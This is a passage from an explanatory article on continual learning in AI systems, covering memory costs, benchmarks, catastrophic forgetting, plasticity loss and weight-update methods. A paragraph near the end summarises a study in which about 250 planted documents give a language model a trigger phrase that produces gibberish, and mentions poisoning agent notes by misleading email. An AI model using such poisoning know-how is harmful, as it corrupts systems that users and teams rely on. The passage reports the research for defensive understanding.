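The other option is to keep the entire history in the context window, as Amodei hopes longer contexts will allow. A million tokens of English text takes up only about 4 megabytes, less than many photographs, but what the model computes from that text needs far more resources.

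For every token in the window, each layer of the network stores pairs of number lists called keys and values. The network compares later tokens with the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant, then takes information from the matching values. Several parts of the layer, called heads, do this separately. Consider a network with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, lists of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes per number. Each token takes up

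2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes. The first 2 is there because the network stores both a key and a value. A million tokens therefore take about 328 gigabytes, some 80,000 times as much as the text. That would fill more than four of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the space for the model's weights.

Patel estimates that six months of work might fill 10 million to 100 million tokens, which would take up 3.3 to 33 terabytes for a single worker. Engineers can reduce this, for example by storing each number in one byte, which halves the figure, or by using networks that keep keys and values for only part of the text. Even so, a thousand-token page of notes would take up only about a third of a gigabyte in this network, so a company has a strong financial reason to prefer notes if they work nearly as well.

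### How much systems gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) compared these methods directly. The benchmark consists of six sequences of problems, in each of which earlier problems contain information that is useful later but that a model could not have learned in training.

| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn from earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
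| Fixing software | 19 | How the code is organised and tested |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, even when they are silent |
| Estimating survival in medical studies | 20 | How the populations in different studies are related |
| Querying a database | 40 | What its tables and codes mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's habits |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows in different places |

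In the database task, the agent answers questions about product reviews stored under obscure names. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better the fewer it needs. After 20 questions, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The poker opponent also changes, and *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) lists five successive stages, the shortest lasting ten hands.

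A strong model may do well at all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran every system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on each problem, and calculated

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average score with history, r₀ is the average score without it, and r_max is the highest possible score. If a system scores 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

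The best system gained 25.4%, averaged over the six tasks. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its complete history in the context window. These are the results for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested with the most methods:

| Method | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
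| Notes that the model writes | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Complete history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves selected memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, which summarises long histories | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model writes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

A safe conclusion from these comparisons is that elaborate memory systems were usually no better than keeping everything in context, and were sometimes much worse. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. It did in most of the comparisons, but Mem0 did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are several percentage points.

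Like compaction, a memory system depends on a guess about what will matter later, which may explain some of the poor results. But some failures had causes other than storage. In *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a talk about the benchmark, Asawa described an agent that had useful information about a medical study in its notes but dismissed it as belonging to a different kind of study. Another agent lowered its sales forecast because it seemed too high, then judged the new forecast too low and returned to the original instead of trying something in between.

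Asawa and colleagues measured how well each system did just after a task changed, when it could rely only on older knowledge, and how well it then adapted. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was best at carrying knowledge across a change but slower to adapt afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its complete history adapted quickly but carried over almost nothing. An agent that needs both abilities might do better with both notes and recent history.

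These sequences are short compared with a job, and Asawa thinks they may not have been long enough to reveal the limits of plain context. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) follows one agent through many questions about a Formula 1 database and argues that the advantage of plain context doesn't last. As the transcript grows, the agent has to process more tokens for every question, even if it has already learned all it needs about the database.

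Newer models have not clearly done better on this benchmark. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 19.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its complete history, almost the same as the 19.5% that Asawa and colleagues found for Opus 4.7. Two other models gained 23.4% and 29.9%. Opus 4.8 gained only 10.3% with Mem0, so plain context still worked better for that model. Gains also varied widely between tasks. With its complete history, Opus 4.8 gained 40.6% on the database task, but its gain at poker was slightly negative. None of these results covers the strongest models of December 2026.

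### Whether experience carries over to new tasks

Agents improve considerably when they can keep working on one problem. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, let agents work for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and found that average scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the level at which the score would eventually flatten out, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of that level, and β controls how steeply the score rises. With the values for Opus 4.8 (0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93), the score rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve. Some of that improvement comes from feedback, but an agent that learned nothing would also get more done in twelve hours than in one. To show that experience is useful beyond the problem at hand, researchers have to give the agent a different problem.

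How much an agent appears to learn depends strongly on which problem it gets next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) points out that many tests put tasks in a row without checking that the early ones help with the later ones. It introduces sequences of programming, research and language problems designed so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures can be reused. These sequences clearly separated good memory designs from bad ones. On ordinary sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A small gain may therefore mean either that the agent failed to learn or that the earlier tasks offered little that could help with the later ones.

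*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents on more realistic work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments that build on one another, and the agent must pass each assignment before attempting the next. In one task, the agent helps a company that still uses an old processor design. It must work out which later bug fixes matter, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check their security, and then write a list of known faults for customers.

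The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback, and it completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment would have a similar completion rate (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24), so the low rate is not by itself evidence that agents lose track as the work goes on. Among the tasks in which Opus 5 reached a given assignment, its pass rate on that assignment was between 66% and 86%, with no steady decline from the first assignment to the last.

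The exam has no version in which the agent starts each task without its earlier notes, so it cannot separate learning from general competence. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that separating them would take a further comparison. The software around a model greatly affected the scores. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments with one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% with another, OpenClaw.

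Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time. The researchers then scored every solution on a hidden test to measure how good the final solution was and how early the agent had found good ones.

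All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led the fresh copies by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, and the stronger Opus 5 finished 0.9 points worse. Most of the early advantage came from producing a first working solution more quickly. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution, no agent with experience improved on it faster than a fresh copy. The agents had apparently acquired useful code and routines more than a better way of doing research.

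In a smaller experiment, every agent started afresh but received written summaries of earlier experiments on either related or unrelated problems. With related summaries, three of the four models found a better first solution but searched less efficiently, while Sonnet 4.6 found a worse first solution but searched more efficiently. For most of the models, final scores were no better with related summaries than with unrelated ones. In one case, very specific advice kept Sonnet using a weaker kind of forecasting method, so a note can evidently mislead an agent even when it is true of the problem it came from. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the individual figures may change.

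### Getting better at a board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose an obscure card-based board game, Earthborne Rangers, to test learning over a longer period. A player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part that Epoch uses. Agents play it repeatedly and can write notes during and between games.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 plays. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible starting decks. Expert advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-writing was not the whole problem. A more detailed guide later helped more.

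Results had changed by October. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten plays than with two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Epoch compared each model's best result in its last two plays with its best result without practice, so the difference measures the value of experience. Epoch also observed that more capable models wrote better notes. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the typical human participant and occasionally matched the best participant.

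This is the clearest evidence that models with fixed weights are becoming better at learning from their own notes, and it took only a few months to appear. But it comes from one game with fixed rules. Part of GPT-6 Astra's initial success came from finding one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used and Epoch then banned. Epoch also tried giving models 18 plays instead of 10 but stopped because the extra practice had little effect, whereas a person may keep improving over dozens of plays.

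## Learning by updating the model's weights

A model that learns through notes reads them with the same weights every time. For practice to change the model itself, developers have to keep training it. This is difficult because the new material has to go into the same weights that hold everything the model already knows.

### How new training erases old answers

A network with only two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs

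y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights are 0.5, so the network correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Someone then trains it to output 0 for the input (1, 0), where it currently outputs 0.5. The weight w₂ has no effect here because it multiplies 0, so only w₁ changes, falling from 0.5 to 0. The network now gives the new answer, but it outputs 0.5 for (1, 1) instead of 1.

The network could have produced both answers, since the weights (0, 1) give the right output for both inputs. But nothing in the new example showed that w₂ should rise. Larger networks behave similarly. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that a network that forgets one task while it trains on another can learn both if developers mix the examples. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and others speculated that the many small changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out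 in their effect on old ones. Three years later, McCloskey and Cohen found that the changes didn't cancel out, and that networks forgot far more than people do.

Mixing old examples with new ones is called replay. If each training step fully corrects one example, replay changes the two weights like this:

| Training example | Weights afterwards | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
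| None yet | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) should give 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) should give 0 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 1) should give 1 | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) should give 0 | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Every round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (0, 1). But replay requires keeping the old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered it impractical when there are many tasks, because the stored material grows in proportion to their number.

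### A spring on every weight

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which doesn't need the old examples. Once a network has learned task A, software estimates how much each weight matters to it. While the network trains on task B, a penalty discourages changes to the important weights:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to A, and λ sets how strongly to protect A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

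In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally to the first answer, so F is 1 for each. If the error is half the square of the mistake, training minimises

½w₁² + (λ/2)[(w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²]

With λ = 1 the result is (0.25, 0.5). The network outputs 0.75 for (1, 1) and 0.25 for (1, 0), and both are wrong. A larger λ makes the first answer better and the second worse, and a smaller λ does the opposite. No value of λ gives (0, 1), because the new example doesn't involve w₂ and its spring holds it at 0.5.

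The first answer depends only on the sum of the weights, so w₂ could rise to make up for a fall in w₁. A separate spring on each weight cannot represent this relationship. A penalty on changes to the sum would lead directly to (0, 1), but penalties of this kind require a number for every pair of weights, or around 10¹⁸ numbers for a network with a billion weights. Elastic weight consolidation therefore treats the weights as independent. Van de Ven and colleagues describe approximations that keep some of the dependencies between weights.

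Large networks usually have many good solutions, so a penalty that pulls each weight separately toward its old value can still be useful. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring 1 for human-level play at each game. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never played more than one game well at a time. With the penalty, it learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on simple image tasks and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

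### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, 2024) demonstrated this by giving an image network thousands of small problems in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The team tested the network only on the current problem, so forgetting earlier ones couldn't lower its score.

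The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early problems. By the 2,000th problem, it did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler kind with no hidden layers. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

A simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did worse. The researchers changed the floor's friction every two million steps so that the robot had to adapt. With a standard training method, it walked well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, it improved for only about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

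Inside these networks, many units had become almost inactive or too similar to one another. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond in many different ways, and long training reduces this variety. Continual backpropagation restores some of it by resetting units that contribute little. It keeps a running score for each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if its output or its outgoing weights are small. From time to time, the method replaces the lowest-scoring unit with a new one that has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so that the new unit doesn't immediately affect the network's answers. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, because they would otherwise score lowest and be replaced before they could become useful.

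In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. After ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a fresh network trained on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed this deficit by resetting about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Simpler remedies sometimes worked too. In the experiment with pairs of images, penalising large weights was enough to keep the network learning for at least 5,000 problems.

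Sutton has also presented continual backpropagation as part of the solution to forgetting, but these experiments don't show that it reduces forgetting. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the network kept training on the old kinds, and in the experiment with pairs, nobody tested it on earlier problems.

Language models can lose plasticity too, though the effect looks smaller. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens per turn. After each full rotation they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. At first, experience with other languages tended to help, especially in the larger models. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The turn at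 which this decline started followed roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that it would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion weights, and after about nine trillion in one with seven billion. They conclude that size delays the problem without preventing it.

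The delay may be long enough for many purposes. The same formula gives about 80 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion weights, which a worker producing 50 million tokens a day would take over 4,000 years to reach. But such a model is more than 300 times larger than any in the experiment, and its pretraining would already count toward the 80 trillion. The ant's collapse also suggests that reinforcement learning may damage plasticity sooner than training on text does.

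### Writing facts into a language model

Forgetting appears much sooner. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts one at a time to Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions it had not seen in training, including some that required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

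The model saw each fact either repeatedly in two fixed formats or in 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After 20 facts, the model trained on repetition answered 1% of questions about the earlier 19 correctly, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples.

When the researchers taught a model later facts with varied examples, its accuracy on an earlier fact rose by about 38 percentage points. Surprisingly, varying the examples for the earlier fact itself had no clear benefit. New training apparently damages earlier knowledge most when it is narrow and repetitive.

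Some facts also left traces after the model stopped answering questions about them correctly. When the model got every question about a fact taught by repetition wrong, the original sentence still typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training. Forgetting may therefore be partly a failure to use information that is still in the weights. A company also can't assume that a model has lost a confidential fact just because it no longer answers questions about it correctly.

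Even 46% is a poor score for 20 sentences. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt, the untrained model answered 91% correctly, though the marking was more lenient. For isolated facts, giving the model a note is still far more reliable than updating its weights.

### Limiting the damage

One way to reduce forgetting is to change only weights that the old material rarely uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model consults only a small selection of slots for each token. When it reads something new, the method scores each slot by

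(share of current use) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

Here B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and b is the number in which the model used the slot. In a sample of 1,000 batches, a slot used in every batch gets a multiplier of log(1001/1001) = 0, so its score is zero however much the model uses it for the new fact. A slot used in only nine batches gets a multiplier of about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

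Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on set of weights and leaves the originals unchanged, reduced it by 71%. Sparse memory reduced it by 11% while the model learned the new facts at least as well. This model had its memory layer from the start of training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that a model given such layers after training also learned quickly and forgot little.

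Another way is to keep the model's behaviour close to what it was. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* describes a method that uses a single model as both teacher and student:

1. The student version receives a task x and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher version receives the same task along with an expert's demonstration c.
3. Training makes the probabilities that the student gives to each token more like the teacher's.

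In its basic form, the method minimises

D(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The method relies on in-context learning. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them when it could see a suitable demonstration, so it had something to teach itself. The teacher's behaviour was also only about half as far from the original model's as the behaviour of a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

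With self-distillation, a model with seven billion weights learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill once training moved to the next. O'Neill and colleagues had less success when they used similar methods to teach single facts. After 20 facts, the models correctly answered at most 31% of questions about earlier ones, which was worse than direct training on varied examples. Self-distillation may suit skills better than isolated facts, but the first experiment covered only three skills, so it doesn't show what would happen after a hundred.

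*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared a wider range of methods on sequences of tasks and likewise found that no method was best overall. Methods that improve the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later stages. Reinforcement learning handled changing facts best, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

### Models that train themselves

In these experiments, people decided what the model should train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) lets the model make part of that decision. Given a new puzzle, the model writes a "self-edit" containing training examples and settings such as the learning rate. Software then trains the model on those examples with those settings. During an earlier practice phase, reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that lead to correct answers.

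A model with about a billion weights succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%) on puzzles from one of Chollet's early tests. Without the practice phase, its self-edits worked 20% of the time, and without any self-edits it solved nothing. The test covered only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training. Because the model adapted separately for each attempt, the result doesn't show whether it could accumulate what it learned. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model.

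Other designs update weights while the model reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues have a model keep training on next-token prediction as it reads a long document, updating some of its weights after each stretch of text. Earlier training prepares the starting weights so that these updates help. A version with three billion weights used longer documents as well as a standard model did, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens because it didn't have to keep every earlier token available. It was much worse than the standard model at finding one exact detail in a long text. The method also starts afresh with each document, so it is more a substitute for a context window than a way to gain lasting knowledge.

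Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024, has a separate memory network that changes most when the input is surprising. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* discusses it alongside Nested Learning, a 2025 paper by the same researchers. Nested Learning adds blocks between the constantly changing context and the fixed weights. These blocks update at different rates, so new information might pass gradually from the fast blocks to the slow ones.

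In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context. A standard model lost the ability to translate the first language when it learned the second. A model with three levels of updating blocks did nearly as well as when it learned only one language. The largest model built entirely on the new design had 1.3 billion weights, though the researchers also adapted an existing model with eight billion.

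### From experiments to products

None of these experiments used a language model with more than eight billion weights, so they are weak evidence about leading models. Commercial use is growing, but the companies have published few measurements. The AI memory company Engram trains a separate add-on for each team on the team's documents and its conversations with AI agents, whereas Cursor pools data from many users.

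In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, name Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. Biderman says that a trained model can sometimes use 100 tokens to answer a question that would take a leading model 100,000, because it has already learned how the team works and doesn't need to search the files. But he was describing his own company's product to an investor, and the interview gives no figures on forgetting. Lin, who also led the work on sparse memory, says that people are still waiting for the first convincing AI "intern" that gets better as they teach it.

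Updating weights has shown clearer benefits in a narrower industrial task. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations introduced over five years. A model had to learn to predict failures for each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The study shows that updating one model can work better than starting again for every product, although predicting machine failures is far simpler than learning an office job.

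### What the hardness results rule out

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-Hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) proves that continual learning is NP-hard in general. It considers a learner that, after every task, must find weights that satisfy all the tasks so far.

In the two-weight network, any weights that add up to 1 solve the first task, and they form a line on a graph of w₁ against w₂. Any weights with w₁ = 0 solve the second task, and they form another line. The lines cross at (0, 1), the only weights that solve both tasks. A learner that remembers only its current weights, (0.5, 0.5), knows one point on the first line and can't work out where the crossing is. Since the next task could be anything, the learner has to remember the whole line. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory.

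In real networks, the sets of acceptable weights have far more complicated shapes than lines. Knoblauch and colleagues showed that finding a point that lies in all of these sets is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) proved in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that a learner that only has to be approximately right can need memory that grows in proportion to k if it sees each of k tasks once. In the worst case, it can't do much better than keeping a separate learner for every task. But it can manage with much less memory if it goes through the tasks several times, with a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of k.

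These theorems concern the hardest possible sequences of tasks, but real tasks usually have a lot in common. The theorems also require that the learner be guaranteed to succeed on everything it has learned so far, a standard people don't meet. A person who has forgotten most of their school chemistry can still be an excellent lawyer. So the theorems rule out a perfect continual learner with limited memory, but not one that learns as well as a person.

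A system that can store its data also avoids much of the difficulty. A worker who produces 50 million tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, fills 73 gigabytes in a year, which fits on a cheap disk. The system can then revisit old data as often as necessary, as Chen and colleagues' multi-pass learner does.

Computing power is a tighter limit than storage. If a system retrained every night on everything it had seen, by the end of a year it would have processed 183 times as much material as if it had trained on each day's material once. Replaying one old example for every new one would only double the computation, but each old example would come up less and less often. The old data may also be unavailable. Feuerriegel notes that industrial machines often produce too much data to keep, and a company that adapts another developer's model rarely has the original training data. Lin and colleagues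 add that modern models go through many rounds of training, so it is hard to know which old material to replay.

### Whether forgetting is the main problem

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* bases its optimism mainly on Titans and Nested Learning. It suggests that the methods will first be used where a developer can compute an update once and share it among many users, for example to add recent news to a model. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether the methods will work at larger scale. One reader objected that models learn mostly from finished books and documents, which contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. With so few examples of learning in its training, a network might have a suitable memory and still be unable to use it.

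*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers have focused too much on forgetting. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. The essay cites evidence that larger networks forget less, especially after pretraining, and that a little retraining can often recover knowledge that seems lost. It describes the lack of cumulative learning as a bigger problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones, but language models don't reliably learn this way.

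The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found support the claim that forgotten knowledge often remains in the model. Their other results suggest why training in stages works while teaching single facts doesn't. Each stage of a developer's training contains hugely varied material, whereas a user's correction may be a single sentence. Software can turn that sentence into varied examples, but in their experiment more than half of the later answers were still wrong. The effect of model size on forgetting isn't settled, since Transformer has reported that larger language models may forget more.

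Forgetting remains a serious obstacle to learning from one person's feedback, even if developers can control it in large training runs. But the essay is right that preventing forgetting wouldn't be enough. A system could remember a thousand facts perfectly and still take as long to learn the next one as it took to learn the first. Byrnes's standard of mastering a new field depends on earlier learning making later learning faster. Most experiments on weight updates measure only how well a model learns new material and how much of the old it keeps. Researchers could test whether learning speeds up by teaching a model a series of connected topics and checking whether each takes fewer examples than the one before.

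The essay also allows that AI may not need continual learning for any particular goal, such as finding new results in mathematics.

### Deciding what goes into the weights

A system that learns from everything it sees would fill its weights with trivia. Biderman says nobody has solved how to decide what to internalise and what to leave in files. He would write down a hotel room number but memorise the password to his home. Facts that change often are better kept in files, since editing a line is much easier than retraining a model. Lin argues that general familiarity with a team's work belongs in the weights, so that the model can notice connections nobody asked it to look for.

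Dishonest users can also corrupt a model that learns from its users. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger one had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Pooling data from more honest users may therefore give little protection. Training a separate model for each team would limit the damage to that team, but an outsider could still send the team's model a misleading email. Someone can also plant false information in an agent's notes, but a bad note is much easier to find and delete than a bad change to the weights.

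Even a well-intentioned update can invalidate earlier safety tests. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", not computing time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the example of a model that has learned to refuse certain requests but may stop refusing them if later training changes what it classifies as harmful. A developer can rerun automatic tests before each update and keep the old weights as a backup, but if the model is updated every night, people can't repeat a month-long review each time.

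### The cost of a model for every user

A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a full copy for each of a million users would take 140 million gigabytes. LoRA needs much less storage. It can keep a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights fixed, train two narrow grids of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and add their product to the original. The narrow grids contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 67 million in the original. An add-on of this kind for the whole model would take up roughly half a gigabyte per user.

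Serving the users is harder than storing their add-ons. A company normally saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, and it loses much of that saving if each user has different weights. With LoRA, the requests can still share the original weights, and only the add-ons differ. Nested Learning would be more expensive to personalise, because almost all of its weights can change during a session.

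Training adds to the cost. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model of eight billion weights on a year of work at 50 million tokens a day would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 600 hours, assuming 400 trillion operations a second. Restating everything in 24 ways would raise that to over 14,000 hours. A business might pay this for a team of engineers, but probably not for every employee, so it would have to choose what the model should learn.

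A company would also have to retrain its add-ons whenever it moved to a new model. If it has kept its records, it can train on old and new material together, so the new add-ons can learn anything the previous ones forgot.
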